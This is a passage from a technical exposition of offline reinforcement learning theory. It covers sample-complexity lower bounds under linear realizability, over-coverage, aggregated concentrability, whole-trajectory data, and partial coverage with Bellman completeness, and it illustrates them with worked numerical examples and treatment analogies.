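The MDP is small, with m = d/2 ordinary states and one extra state, the hub, at each step. Every episode starts at the first step's hub. From an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next step's hub, and action 2 leads to the ordinary state with the same number at the next step. From the hub, both actions lead to the next hub.

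Each of the m ordinary states has one unit feature vector for action 1 and another for action 2. In the hub, both actions have the same feature vector, which is the sum of the m vectors for action 1, divided by √m so that its length is 1. If action 1 has the same value v in all m ordinary states, the hub's value must be m × v/√m = √m × v, because values are linear in the features.

The ordinary states give no reward until the last step, where the reward is +1 or −1 with a mean of $r_0$. The hubs give whatever rewards produce their required values. With 8 features and 5 decisions, √m is 2, and the expected rewards and values are as follows.

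| Step | Value of action 1 in an ordinary state | Reward in the hub | Value of the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (last) | $r_0$ | $2r_0$ | $2r_0$ |
| 4 | $2r_0$ | $2r_0$ | $4r_0$ |
| 3 | $4r_0$ | $4r_0$ | $8r_0$ |
| 2 | $8r_0$ | $8r_0$ | $16r_0$ |
| 1 | $16r_0$ | $16r_0$ | $32r_0$ |

The values of action 2 depend on the policy, but they can be anything without breaking linearity because this action has its own features.

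Compare a world where $r_0$ = 0 with one where $r_0$ = 1/32. The value of the first hub is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. The data contain every ordinary state with both actions, equally often, but no hubs. The recorded transitions are the same in both worlds, and so are the rewards before the last step. The worlds differ only in the probability of a +1 reward at the last step, which is 50% in the first and 51.6% in the second. Telling them apart takes on the order of 32², or about a thousand, tuples.

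In general, the value of the first hub is $m^{H/2}r_0$, so $r_0$ can be as small as $m^{-H/2}$ and still change that value from 0 to 1. With 10 features and 20 decisions, the probability of +1 changes from 0.5 to about 0.50000005. Detecting such a small bias takes on the order of $m^H$ coin tosses, which gives the lower bound.

The same construction makes it hard to choose a policy. If the agent must first choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the first hub, the right choice depends on whether the hub is worth 0 or 1.

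### Unbiased estimates with enormous variance

The same assumptions make learning easy when there is only one decision to make. The recorded rewards are then noisy observations of the function to be estimated, and feature coverage ensures that they contain information about every direction in feature space. If the noise in each reward has variance at most 1, the least-squares prediction from n tuples with d features has a standard error of at most √(d/n) for any state-action pair, including pairs that never appear in the data. With 10 features and 100,000 tuples, this bound is 0.01.

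Least-squares policy evaluation, a linear version of fitted Q-iteration for a fixed policy, repeats this regression backward from the last step. In the hub example with 10 features, 20 decisions and a million tuples per step, the estimated value of the last hub has a standard error of about 0.003. One step earlier, the method uses this estimate as the value of action 1 in all the ordinary states, so these values all have the same error. When the regression combines the five states to predict the next hub, these identical errors add up instead of partly cancelling as independent errors would, so the error grows by a factor of √5.

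This happens 19 times. By the first hub, the standard error is about 14,000, although the quantity being estimated is either 0 or 1. The estimate is still unbiased because positive and negative errors are equally likely. A learner could truncate impossible values such as 14,000, but the truncated estimate would be just as uninformative. The lower bound also rules out any cleverer estimator. Wang and his co-authors call the effect *geometric error amplification*. It was already a concern in the analysis of particular algorithms, and they describe their instances as the first concrete examples of it occurring despite realizability.

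The Bellman error on the data does not reveal the failure. The fitted function satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on every recorded pair before the last step, and its error at the last step is tiny. The large Bellman errors are all in the hubs. If the class were Bellman complete, the Bellman error would be a linear function of the features. Because the data cover every feature direction, a linear function that is zero on the data is zero everywhere, so large errors in the hubs would also produce errors on the data.

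If the learner could run π from the recorded states and observe the total return, each return would be a direct observation of $Q^\pi$, as in the one-decision case. Wang and colleagues point out that a classical method that collects new returns for each policy it evaluates can find a near-optimal policy with only a polynomial number of samples. But collecting those returns requires running untested policies in the environment.

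### Data that resemble the policy

Least-squares policy evaluation does work if the data are close enough to what π would produce. Wang and his co-authors measure this one step at a time. Let $\Lambda_h$ be the feature covariance matrix of the data at step h. Let $\bar\Lambda_h$ be the covariance matrix obtained by taking the recorded pairs of the previous step, moving to their next states and choosing π's action there. For the first step, it uses the starting state. If $\bar\Lambda_h$ is at most $C_h$ times $\Lambda_h$ in every direction, then with N tuples per step and probability at least 1−δ, the squared error is at most of the order of

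$$\Big(\prod_{h=1}^{H} C_h\Big)\, dH^5 \sqrt{\frac{d\ln(dH/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The factors multiply, like importance sampling weights, so over many steps the bound is useful only if nearly all the factors are close to 1. In the hub example with 10 features, half the recorded tuples lead to a hub, which makes every $C_h$ at least 5.

This condition can conflict with coverage. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* that, for a navigation task, good coverage means data from many places, whereas low distribution shift means data that resemble the target policy's own. Under Bellman completeness, there is no need to choose between the two, because errors don't grow from step to step. The regression then reproduces the average of the next state's errors at every state and action, and an average cannot exceed the largest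 error it includes.

### Between exponential and infinite

In the two-state example for discounted problems, no amount of data helps, which makes it worse than the hub example. Amortila and his co-authors ask whether this gap reflects a fundamental difference between discounted and finite-horizon problems. Part of the gap comes from how well the data covers the features. In their example with d copies, the smallest eigenvalue is γ²/d, slightly below the best possible value of 1/d.

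Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study the cases in between. They build discounted problems where the smallest eigenvalue is q/d, for any q from γ² to 1. The data mix tuples like those in the two-state example, which contain no information about the unknown rewards, with tuples from a discounted version of the hub example. At q = γ², only the uninformative tuples remain, so even infinite data are not enough. At q = 1, the best possible feature coverage, there are no uninformative tuples, and the number of samples needed is finite but grows exponentially with the number of features. With γ = 0.95, the exponential factor is about 450 million for 60 features, so the problem is solvable in principle but not in practice.

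### A data collector who may choose anything

All of these examples use badly chosen data. The hub example with 10 features and 20 decisions has only 240 state-action pairs, and a dataset containing all of them equally often would make evaluation easy. Zanette asks whether the best possible dataset always solves the problem when value functions are linear.

His data collector is powerful but cannot adapt, because it must make all its choices before it sees any results. It knows the full list of possible MDPs and the learner's algorithm, but not which MDP is the true one. It can pick individual state-action pairs, or choose a set of policies to run from any starting states. The learner then gets the exact expected reward and transition probabilities for every pair in the dataset, as if it had infinitely many records of each.

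The difficulty is again bootstrapping. If a pair with features φ leads to a pair with features φ⁺, the Bellman equation for a linear function is

$$(\phi - \gamma\phi^+)^\top\theta = r.$$

The collector chooses φ, but the learner gets information about θ only along φ − γφ⁺, and φ⁺ depends on the unknown MDP. In the two-state example, φ − γφ⁺ = γ − γ = 0. With more features, the collector can choose vectors that cover every direction, but the transitions can still leave φ − γφ⁺ with no component in one of those directions.

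Zanette's clearest example has three states. In the starting state, the learner can take a guaranteed reward of ½ and stop, or choose an action $a$, a $d$-dimensional vector with non-negative entries and length at most 1. The action leads to the middle state with probability $a^\top w/\gamma$, capped at 1, where $w$ is a hidden vector of length 1. Otherwise the episode ends. The middle state offers the same vectors with the same consequences. The problem has two versions, one in which no vector earns a reward and one in which a vector earns $a^\top w - \gamma$ if this is positive.

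In the second world, always choosing w earns 1−γ at every step, for a return of 1. The optimal value of any vector a is $a^\top w$, so realizability holds. In the first world, the optimal value of every vector is 0. The learner must identify which world it is in to decide whether to take the certain ½, but the rewards differ only for vectors very close to w. For γ = 0.99, the rewards for a vector of length 1 differ only if it is within about 8 degrees of w.

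In two dimensions, a dozen vectors would be enough to test every possible w, but the number grows exponentially with the dimension. For d = 20 and γ = 0.99, Zanette's bound is about 76 billion distinct state-action pairs. With fewer, some w remains untested, and no learner can do better than chance at telling the two worlds apart. More records of the same pairs don't help, because the learner already has complete information about them. Classical optimal experimental design, which chooses measurements to cover the feature space as well as possible, uses at most d(d+1)/2 distinct pairs, or 210 here.

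An online learner needs 21 policies, each run for one step with the same exact feedback. It tries a short vector along each of the 20 axes, and the probability of reaching the middle state gives the corresponding entry of w. It then tries w and checks for a reward. The offline dataset can include those 20 vectors, so an offline learner can also work out w, but it cannot then try w to check for a reward.

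This differs from the combination lock, in which a fixed logging policy rarely reaches the important state. Here the collector can reach any pair, but it can't identify which one matters until the first results arrive. If the collector chooses pairs directly instead of running policies, Zanette proves an exponential bound even when the value function of every policy is linear.

Online learning can also require exponentially many samples. Wang, Wang and Kakade, in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, discuss an earlier result by Weisz and colleagues, who showed this for some problems where only the optimal value function is linear, even if the learner can query a simulator at any state. Zanette's result shows that offline learning can be exponentially harder than online learning, but not that it is harder in every problem with linear values.

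### Is feature coverage simply the wrong condition?

The most natural objection to these results is that the data leave out states that matter. The two-state dataset omits the only state with an unknown reward. The hub dataset omits the state in which every episode begins. A single record from that state would show which world produced the data, since with 10 features, for example, the reward there is 0 in one world and 0.55 in the other. $C_\pi$ is infinite in both examples, so nobody who measured coverage by state-action pairs would have expected success.

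This reply is correct about those two examples, but visiting every state isn't enough either. In another version by Wang and his co-authors, a fixed logging policy generates the data and visits every state at every step. It never takes certain actions in the hubs, and the policy to be evaluated takes one of them. Feature coverage is again the best possible, though now only the evaluated policy needs to have a linear value function. By their argument, evaluating that policy requires on the order of $(d/2-1)^{H-2}$ tuples, which is about 69 billion for $d=10$ features and $H=20$ decisions. Medical records have this kind of gap when doctors see every kind of patient but never prescribe a particular drug to some of them.

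Stronger coverage conditions avoid these lower bounds. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) gives an algorithm that needs realizability and a strict form of concentrability, but not completeness. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, Tkachuk and Weisz (2024) prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough to find a near-optimal policy if every policy has a linear value function and the data consist of whole trajectories that cover every policy. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) extends this work to policy evaluation. With independent tuples instead of trajectories, even a bounded $C_\pi$ for every policy can be insufficient.

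But requiring coverage of state-action pairs instead of features gives up much of the benefit of using features, which was to make up for missing records. These results show that features can't be relied on to do this over many decisions unless the function class is also Bellman complete.

### What a good representation has to do

The features often come from a pretrained neural network, and the usual test of them is whether a simple function of the features predicts the target well. In the hub example, the features pass this test perfectly for every policy at every step, but evaluation still fails. For offline learning, the features must also be able to represent the result of applying the Bellman update to incorrect value estimates built from them, which the usual test doesn't check.

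Larger function classes don't remove the problem. A neural network that can represent all the linear functions in these examples faces the same lower bounds, since it has at least as many candidates to choose from. Wang, Salakhutdinov and their co-authors also found substantial error amplification in experiments that used features from networks trained on the same task.

A learned representation can also make the data look more complete than they are. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is easy to compute from a dataset, but a direction counts as covered by this measure if the features of any recorded pair point that way. In the two-state example, the unseen state has the same feature direction as the recorded one, so the eigenvalue does not show that a state is missing. The same problem occurs if a network gives a dangerous situation that never appears in the data nearly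 the same features as a familiar one.

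## Why covering the states is not enough without Bellman completeness

The hard examples for feature coverage either use data that omit important states or actions, or use environments that no dataset can cover. If the data instead cover, at every step, every state-action pair that any policy can reach, and the function class F is Bellman complete, then fitted Q-iteration finds a near-optimal policy. Chen and Jiang conjectured that completeness cannot be replaced here by realizability, which requires only that F contain $Q^\star$. They expected that, even with all-policy coverage, no algorithm could find a near-optimal policy from a number of samples polynomial in the horizon, the concentrability coefficient, ln|F|, 1/ε and 1/δ.

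### What a counterexample would need

Their formal statement covers only algorithms that, like fitted Q-iteration, access each state solely through its *value profile*, the list of values that the functions in F give it. Without this restriction, a learner given a list $\mathcal{M}$ of possible MDPs can use the earlier fix of adding each value function's updates under every listed MDP. A variant of fitted Q-iteration keeps these updates in a second class, so one round of additions is enough, and the learner then needs about $C\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ tuples. For a billion MDPs, $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$ is only about 21, so a counterexample needs a far longer list.

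It also needs many states. If two states have the same value profile and F contains $Q^\star$, then $Q^\star$ is the same in both, and the learner can safely merge them. Chen and Jiang show that a learner using a table of merged states can find a near-optimal policy with polynomially many samples in the number of states, provided the data contain all state-action pairs about equally often.

The feature-coverage results left the conjecture open because their examples lack state coverage. Those examples have deterministic transitions, so adding state coverage would have made them easy. When each action has only one possible next state, the squared gap between f(s,a) and r + γ max f(s′) contains no noise from random transitions and needs no correction. Choosing the function with the smallest gap then works given only realizability and all-policy coverage. A counterexample therefore needs both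 state coverage and random transitions.

### A hidden subset of states

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) found one in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their first theorem says that for every S ≥ 9 and every γ between ½ and 1, there is a family of MDPs with at most S states and two actions, a class F of only two functions, and a data distribution with these properties:

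- F contains the value function $Q^\pi$ of every policy π, in every MDP of the family.
- The concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, even when each step counts separately.
- Any algorithm that uses fewer than $c\,S^{1/3}$ samples has an expected loss of at least $c'/(1-\gamma)$ in some MDP of the family, where c and c′ are fixed positive constants.

The theorem applies to all algorithms, including those with access to more than value profiles. The proof shows that with up to $(S-5)^{1/3}/20$ samples, the loss is at least $\gamma^2/(32(1-\gamma))$, which for γ = 0.95 is 2.8% of the largest possible return. If a state consists of forty laboratory values with ten levels each, there are $10^{40}$ states, and this lower bound on the loss holds for up to about a trillion samples.

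The example has a single real decision, which we can picture as a choice between two treatments. Treatment 1 leads to a state W with a known reward of 3γ/8 at every later step. Treatment 2 leads to one of a huge number of intermediate states, chosen at random from a hidden subset that Foster and his co-authors call *planted*. No policy reaches the unplanted states. From an intermediate state, both actions have the same effect, leading to one of three final states, X, Y or Z, each of which then gives a constant reward forever. The family contains two kinds of world.

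| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Next state from a planted state | X 1/4, Y 3/4 | X 1/2, Y 1/2 |
| Next state from an unplanted state | Z 3/4, Y 1/4 | Z 1/2, Y 1/2 |
| Reward per step in X, Y and Z | 1, 0 and 1/3 | 1, 0 and 1 |
| Expected final reward per step from any intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better treatment | 1 | 2 |

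Half of the data come from the intermediate states, which are all equally common, planted or not. An eighth comes from the first decision and the rest from W, X and Y. No tuple starts in Z, so its reward never appears. Leaving out Z does not raise the concentrability coefficient, because no policy reaches it.

In World A, half of the intermediate states are planted and a quarter of the transitions from those lead to X, so X is the next state in 1/8 of the intermediate tuples. In World B, a quarter of the intermediate states are planted and half of the transitions from those lead to X, which again gives 1/8. In both worlds, Z is the next state in 3/8 of these tuples and Y in half. The function class does not help distinguish the worlds either, since each of its two functions gives all intermediate states the same value.

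The only remaining information comes from repeated states. Records of treatment 2 contain planted states, and if one of these states is also the start of another tuple, the learner sees where a planted state leads. Such repeats are rare, and by the birthday-paradox argument, collecting enough of them takes on the order of $\sqrt{S}$ tuples. That many tuples is therefore enough for this family, and the theorem gives a lower bound of order $S^{1/3}$.

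To prove the bound, Foster and his co-authors average the dataset's distribution over all planted subsets, separately for each world. They then bound the total variation distance between the two averages, which measures how well the best possible test can tell them apart. It ranges from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The loss in the worst MDP is at least $\gamma^2/(16(1-\gamma))$ times one minus this distance, and the distance is at most ½ as long as the sample size is at most $(S-5)^{1/3}/20$.

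### How extra data can do harm

If the intermediate tuples came only from planted states, about 50 of them would be enough to tell, with roughly 95% confidence, whether X follows a quarter or half of the time. The unplanted states make the problem hard, even though they don't affect the decision. Foster and his co-authors call this *over-coverage*. In its strong form, the data include states that no policy can reach.

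A hospital might create something similar by pooling its records with those of a clinic whose patients are of a kind it never sees. If each record were labeled with its source, the hospital could exclude the clinic's records. The learner in the theorem has no such labels, and the number of possible planted subsets is exponential in the number of states.

That number is also why completeness would rule the example out. The update of World A's value function in a World B MDP is three times as large for planted states as for unplanted ones (γ/2 and γ/6, before dividing by 1−γ), so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible planted subset. The logarithm of its size would be proportional to the number of states, and so would the sample size in the guarantee for fitted Q-iteration. Some methods replace completeness with a second function class that contains the ratios between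 a policy's occupancy and the data distribution. These ratios also depend on the planted subset, so that class would have to be just as large.

An online learner could easily solve this problem by giving treatment 2 a few dozen times and seeing how often X follows, regardless of the number of states. The problem is also linear with d = 2 if we use the two functions in F as features. The gap between online and offline learning can therefore grow without limit even with two features, whereas in Zanette's examples it grew with the number of features.

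### Data from a real policy

No policy could have produced the dataset in this example. If a policy visited the unplanted states often, it would also reach Z often. All-policy coverage would then require many records of Z, and a single reward from Z is enough to identify the world.

Foster and his co-authors avoid this problem by stacking L layers of intermediate states. Unplanted states in one layer lead mostly to planted states in the next, and only the last layer's unplanted states lead to Z. Treatment 2 enters layer l with probability proportional to $2^{-l}$. All states are now reachable, but every policy reaches Z with probability at most of order $2^{-L}$, so the data need to include Z only about that often. The logging policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and the data come from its first two steps. The coefficient is at most 32L.

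The resulting theorem again has two actions, a class of two functions and $Q^\pi$ in F for every policy. For any S ≥ 9, any γ between ½ and 1, and any limit C ≥ 64 on the concentrability coefficient, an algorithm has an expected loss of at least a constant c′ in some MDP if it uses fewer than

$$c \cdot \min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

samples. The requirement no longer grows with the number of states alone. It is either polynomial in that number or exponential in the coefficient or the horizon.

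For example, L can be 20 when γ = 0.95 and C = 640. A dataset of a million tuples then has at most a 12% chance of containing a tuple that starts in Z, and the proof shows that such a dataset isn't enough if there are at least $5 \times 10^{29}$ states. However, the guaranteed loss is only about 0.008, while the largest possible return is 20. The first theorem guarantees a loss of 0.56 for the same discount factor.

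Over-coverage is weaker here because every state is reachable. But the data still contain many tuples from unplanted states that a policy rarely visits at other steps of the episode, and these tuples hide what happens in the planted states.

### Merged states and whole trajectories

The data are still artificial because they stop after two steps, while a hospital that records two visits per patient usually records the later ones too. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* and ask whether the problem remains hard when the data come from every step of one logging policy. They study off-policy evaluation and assume only that F contains the value function of the policy being evaluated.

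They begin with the case where there are so many states that each appears at most once in the data. If every function in F gives two states the same values, the learner cannot use F or the data to tell them apart, so it may as well merge them. Merging produces an *aggregated MDP*, in which a merged state's transitions are the average over the tuples that belong to it. Coverage in this MDP can be much worse than in the real one. In Foster and his co-authors' first example, all intermediate states merge into one, and 3/8 of its transitions lead to Z. Treatment 2 therefore reaches a state in the aggregated MDP that is not in the data, so the coefficient is infinite instead of 16.

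Jia and his co-authors define the *aggregated concentrability coefficient* of the evaluated policy as

$$\bar C = \max_{h,\,I}\; \frac{\bar d^\pi_h(I)}{d^D_h(I,\pi)},$$

where I is any set of merged states that the policy visits with probability at least ε at step h of the aggregated MDP. The numerator is that probability, and the denominator is how often the data for step h contain those states together with the policy's action. They find that $\bar C$, and not the ordinary coefficient, determines the worst-case number of samples. From any environment, logging policy and way of merging states, they build a class of problems in which evaluation to precision ε takes at least the order of $\bar C/\epsilon$ samples, up to logarithms. They also give an algorithm that needs at most the order of $\bar C H^6\ln(|F|/\delta)/\epsilon^4$, with $\bar C$ computed at a finer threshold.

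They next find that $\bar C$ can be exponential in the horizon even if the logging policy covers every policy well at every step. In their three-state example, action 1 leads from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, where the episode stays. Action 2, taken in state 1 or 2, stays in the same state with probability ½ and otherwise leads to state 3. The logging policy takes action 1 only once in H² decisions, while the policy to be evaluated always takes it. F cannot distinguish states 1 and 2.

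In the true MDP, the evaluated policy is always in state 3 from the third step on. But state 1 is initially H−1 times as common in the data as state 2, so the merged state behaves mostly like state 1, and action 1 appears to keep the policy there. For H = 20, the policy's probability of being in the merged state at the last step is still about 9% in the aggregated MDP. Only about one in a million data records at that step is in the merged state, and only one in 400 of those contains action 1. This makes $\bar C$ at least 34 million, while the ordinary coefficient is about 14,000 for the worst policy. To turn this into a lower bound, Jia and his co-authors represent each of the three states by a huge number of different observations, so that the learner cannot tell which observations belong to which state. Evaluation then takes $2^{\Omega(H)}$ samples, although the ordinary coefficient is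 only of order H³ and F has two members.

Whole trajectories would make this example easy, because they show what follows two uses of action 1 in a row. The last of the three findings is a general way to remove that advantage. Jia et al. replace each step with K copies. In all but the last copy, action 1 leaves the state unchanged, and action 2 replaces it with a fresh draw from the logging policy's distribution at that step. The logging policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 in these extra copies, so with K = 21 the chance that it never draws a new state is about one in a million. Once it draws one, what comes after is independent of what came before, and the trajectory is no more informative than separate tuples. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, so its value doesn't change. Evaluation still takes $2^{\Omega(H)}$ trajectories, with an ordinary coefficient of order H⁵.

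This construction answers the objection about missing steps, but it uses an unusual environment. In medical terms, a treatment would turn a patient into a different patient chosen at random from everyone at the same stage, which no real treatment does. Hospital trajectories may contain the long-range information that the construction erases. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every environment satisfying the stated conditions.

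### Comparing value functions in pairs

Stronger coverage can make up for the lack of completeness. Before the conjecture was settled, *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, by Xie and Jiang, described an algorithm called the batch value-function tournament. It builds on the fact that fitted Q-iteration is stable if F consists of all functions that are constant on each group in some partition of the state-action pairs. Regression then averages the targets within each group, and averaging never increases the largest error. If such a class contains $Q^\star$, and unlimited data cover every pair, $Q^\star$ is the only function that an update leaves unchanged.

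Most classes don't have this form. One could round all values and group the pairs on which every function in F is constant, but with 100 levels and a million functions there could be up to $100^{1{,}000{,}000}$ groups. The tournament compares two functions at a time, which gives at most 100², or 10,000. For each pair f and f′, it

1. groups the state-action pairs on which both rounded functions are constant,
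2. applies one update to f by averaging the targets in each group,
3. measures how far the result is from f on the data.

The algorithm returns the function whose largest distance over all comparisons is smallest. $Q^\star$ has a small distance in every comparison. A bad function may also have a small distance in most comparisons, but when it is compared with $Q^\star$, the grouping is fine enough to give it a large one. The guarantee does not depend on the results of comparisons that do not involve $Q^\star$.

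In the clinic example, fitted Q-iteration got stuck on the stray function f. No two of the six state-action pairs have the same values under both $Q^\star$ and f, so each pair forms its own group. With unlimited records, the update leaves $Q^\star$ unchanged but moves f by 0.7 on (worse, standard), which is a root mean square distance of 0.06 on the data. The tournament therefore picks $Q^\star$.

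The guarantee requires two things of the data. Every action must have a probability of at least $1/C_A$ in every recorded state, and the ratio

$$\frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{d^D(s')}$$

must be at most $C_S$ for all s, a and s′, with the same limit for starting states. Foster and his co-authors call the condition on this ratio pushforward concentrability. With $C = C_A C_S$, the tournament needs about

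$$n \approx \frac{C^2\ln(|F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}$$

tuples, up to logarithms, for a loss of at most ε times the largest return. Take a million functions, C = 4, γ = 0.95, ε = 5% and 95% confidence. Ignoring constants, this gives about $10^{18}$ tuples, compared with 4.3 billion for fitted Q-iteration with a complete class. The tournament also has to go through every pair of functions, so it is practical only for a short list of candidates.

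The stronger condition matters because errors spread through the aggregated MDP, which can reach states that the real MDP never reaches. Averaging transition probabilities that satisfy the limit $C_S$ preserves the limit, so the condition still holds however states are merged. The condition rules out both examples by Foster and his co-authors. In the first, Z follows unplanted states but never starts a tuple, which makes the ratio infinite. In the layered version, the ratio for Z is at least $4 \times 2^L$. Data that met the condition with a moderate $C_S$ would include enough records of Z to reveal its reward.

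Many environments cannot meet this condition with a small $C_S$. If some state and action lead to s′ with certainty, then s′ must make up at least $1/C_S$ of the data. A deterministic environment with a million different next states therefore has a $C_S$ of at least a million. The condition suits environments with very random transitions, or low-rank MDPs with a well-chosen data distribution.

### Skipping states where the action hardly matters

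Tkachuk and Weisz keep ordinary all-policy coverage and change the other two assumptions. The data are whole trajectories from one logging policy, and the value function of every policy is linear in d known features. They prove that the order of

$$\frac{C^4 H^7 d^4}{\epsilon^2}$$

trajectories is enough, up to logarithms, to find a policy within ε of optimal, regardless of the number of states. The value functions may also deviate slightly from linearity.

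Linear value functions alone don't make the class Bellman complete. A state's *range* is the largest difference that the choice of action there can make to the value of any policy. If no state has a small range, an MDP with linear value functions is also a linear MDP, in which the Bellman update of any function is linear. States with a small range can make completeness fail, but the learner loses little by acting arbitrarily in them. It can therefore follow the logging policy through them and treat each such stretch as one transition, whose reward is the sum of the rewards along the way. The class is approximately Bellman complete in the resulting problem.

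Skipping states requires trajectories, because a learner with separate tuples cannot tell where a skipped stretch ends or add up its rewards. In the treatment example, the intermediate states have a range of zero, since both actions do the same thing there. A learner with trajectories can skip them and compare the total reward after each treatment. Trajectories also cannot include unreachable states. About 50 trajectories that begin with treatment 2 would be enough to identify the world.

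The result is consistent with the trajectory-based lower bound, in which F contains the value function of only the evaluated policy. Policies that sometimes redraw the state have value functions outside F. The later extension of this work to policy evaluation confirms that the results differ because of the assumption about value functions, not because one task is to evaluate a policy and the other is to find one.

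For C = 2, H = 20, d = 10 and a loss of 5% of the largest return, the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{14}$ trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner doesn't know in advance which states to skip, so it searches over guesses, each describing the range with a limited number of parameter vectors per step. Tkachuk and Weisz leave open whether an algorithm could do this in reasonable computing time. But keeping each patient's records linked costs a hospital very little, and they recommend collecting whole trajectories wherever possible.

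## Why partial coverage can fail even with Bellman completeness

The guarantee for fitted Q-iteration requires all-policy coverage and Bellman completeness. Version-space pessimism needs only single-policy coverage, but the function class F must contain the value function of every candidate policy and be complete for each policy's Bellman update. Conservative Q-Learning and similar methods estimate only the optimal value function $Q^\star$, so the natural assumptions for them are that F contains $Q^\star$ and is complete for the ordinary Bellman update, and that the data cover the optimal policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that no algorithm can succeed under these assumptions alone.

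### Two branches with the same optimal value

We can picture the example as a course of treatment. At the first visit, the patient gets treatment u or v. One of them leads to a random state in a group $W_A$, the other to a random state in a group $W_B$. Each group has m states, and the learner doesn't know which states belong to which group. No decisions are made in these intermediate states. All states in $W_A$ lead to a final state A, and all states in $W_B$ lead to a final state B, where the patient gets treatment x, y or z. The final rewards depend on which of x and y is harmful.

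| Final state and treatment | Reward if y is harmful | Reward if x is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A, x | 1 | −2 |
| A, y | −2 | 1 |
| A, z | 0 | 0 |
| B, x | 0 | −2 |
| B, y | −2 | 0 |
| B, z | 1 | 1 |

The first treatment also gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ if it leads to $W_A$ and ½ + Δ if it leads to $W_B$. The MDPs form four families, because either u or v may lead to $W_A$ and either x or y may be harmful. Each family contains one MDP for every way of dividing the 2m intermediate states into two equal groups.

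The best possible final reward is 1 in both A and B, so the optimal policy goes to B for the extra Δ and then gives z, for a total of 3/2 + Δ.

The data come from doctors who chose between u and v by coin toss and always gave z at the end. These records cover the optimal policy with a coefficient of 2, but they never include x or y. In state A, a learner that guesses between x and y earns −0.5 on average, so it should give z for a reward of 0. Going through A is then worth ½, about 1 less than going through B, so the learner has to find out which first treatment leads to B.

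### Why the learner cannot find the right branch

The learner could compare the rewards of u and v, but these differ by only Δ on average, so telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² tuples. It could also look for an intermediate state that appears in two tuples, one in which u leads to that state and another that starts from it. By the birthday-paradox argument, finding such a match takes on the order of $\sqrt{|S|}$ tuples, where |S| is the number of states.

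The function class doesn't help either. It has four members, one for each combination of the better first treatment and the harmful final one, and all four give every intermediate state the value 1. The class is Bellman complete. Applying the Bellman update to any of the four functions gives 1 in the intermediate states, because the best final reward is 1 in both A and B. One step earlier, the update gives the true first reward plus 1, which matches a function in the class. In the earlier example with planted states, completeness would have required a separate function for every possible hidden subset. Here four functions are enough because the two groups have the same optimal value.

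For any Δ from 0 to ¼ and an arbitrarily large number of states, Liu and colleagues prove that an expected loss of at most ε requires at least

$$\Omega\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\min\left\{\sqrt{|S|},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}\right)$$

tuples. The factor 1/ε comes from adding a new starting state that leads to the hard problem with probability only 4ε and otherwise to a harmless chain of states. Most of the data then come from the harmless chain.

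With $10^8$ states and Δ = 0.01, both terms in the minimum are $10^4$. Suppose the learner has 1,000 tuples for each step of the original problem. The chance of a match is about 1%, and the first treatment with the higher average reward is the wrong one about 38% of the time. Choosing by that average loses about 0.38 in expectation, a quarter of the best possible return. With 10,000 tuples for each step, the learner can expect one match, which is enough to identify the better first treatment. The proof uses looser constants, which for the same numbers guarantee a loss of ¼ only up to about 150 tuples per step.

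Whole trajectories would make the problem easy, since each one shows whether u or v led to B. To remove this advantage, Liu and colleagues use the redrawing device of Jia and his co-authors. They repeat the intermediate layer about H times and add an action that costs 2 and moves the patient to a random state from either group. The logging policy takes this action half the time, so for H = 20 only one trajectory in 65,536 still shows where the first treatment led. The coverage coefficient is still at most 4, and the lower bound becomes

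$$\Omega\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}\min\left\{2^H,\ \sqrt{|S|},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}\right)$$

trajectories, where poly(H) is a polynomial in the horizon. Like the result of Jia and his co-authors, this version says little about ordinary hospital trajectories.

### A known value function and an unsafe choice

Confusing u with v reduces the expected return by about 1, whereas in most problems confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ reduces it by only Δ. The loss is larger here because $Q^\star(u)$ and $Q^\star(v)$ assume optimal treatment afterward, and the learner knows the optimal final treatment in B but not in A.

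The learner therefore knows $Q^\star$ to within 0.01 for every state and action in the data, and that the whole function is one of four candidates. It still can't tell which policy is safe to deploy, because that requires the value of a different policy, one that always gives z at the end.

The guarantee of Xie and colleagues for version-space pessimism does not contradict the lower bound, because its assumption excludes small function classes like the one in this example. The value function of the policy that always gives z is 0 on $W_A$ and 1 on $W_B$. If F has to contain this function in every possible MDP, it needs a member for each way of dividing the intermediate states between $W_A$ and $W_B$. With $10^8$ states, ln|F| is then at least 69 million, and the number of tuples in the guarantee grows in proportion to ln|F|.

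Linear classes are an exception. Golowich and Moitra prove that if a linear class is Bellman complete, it is also complete for the update of every policy that is greedy with respect to one of its functions. Ordinary completeness therefore gives a pessimistic learner much of what it needs to evaluate policies. The four functions above cannot belong to a Bellman complete linear class, because such a class would also contain their averages. Averaging the two possible reward functions for the final step gives x and y values of −0.5 in A and −1 in B, so z is the best choice in both. The update of this average is 0 on $W_A$ and 1 on $W_B$, and no linear combination of the four functions has these values.

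### Decision complexity and estimation error

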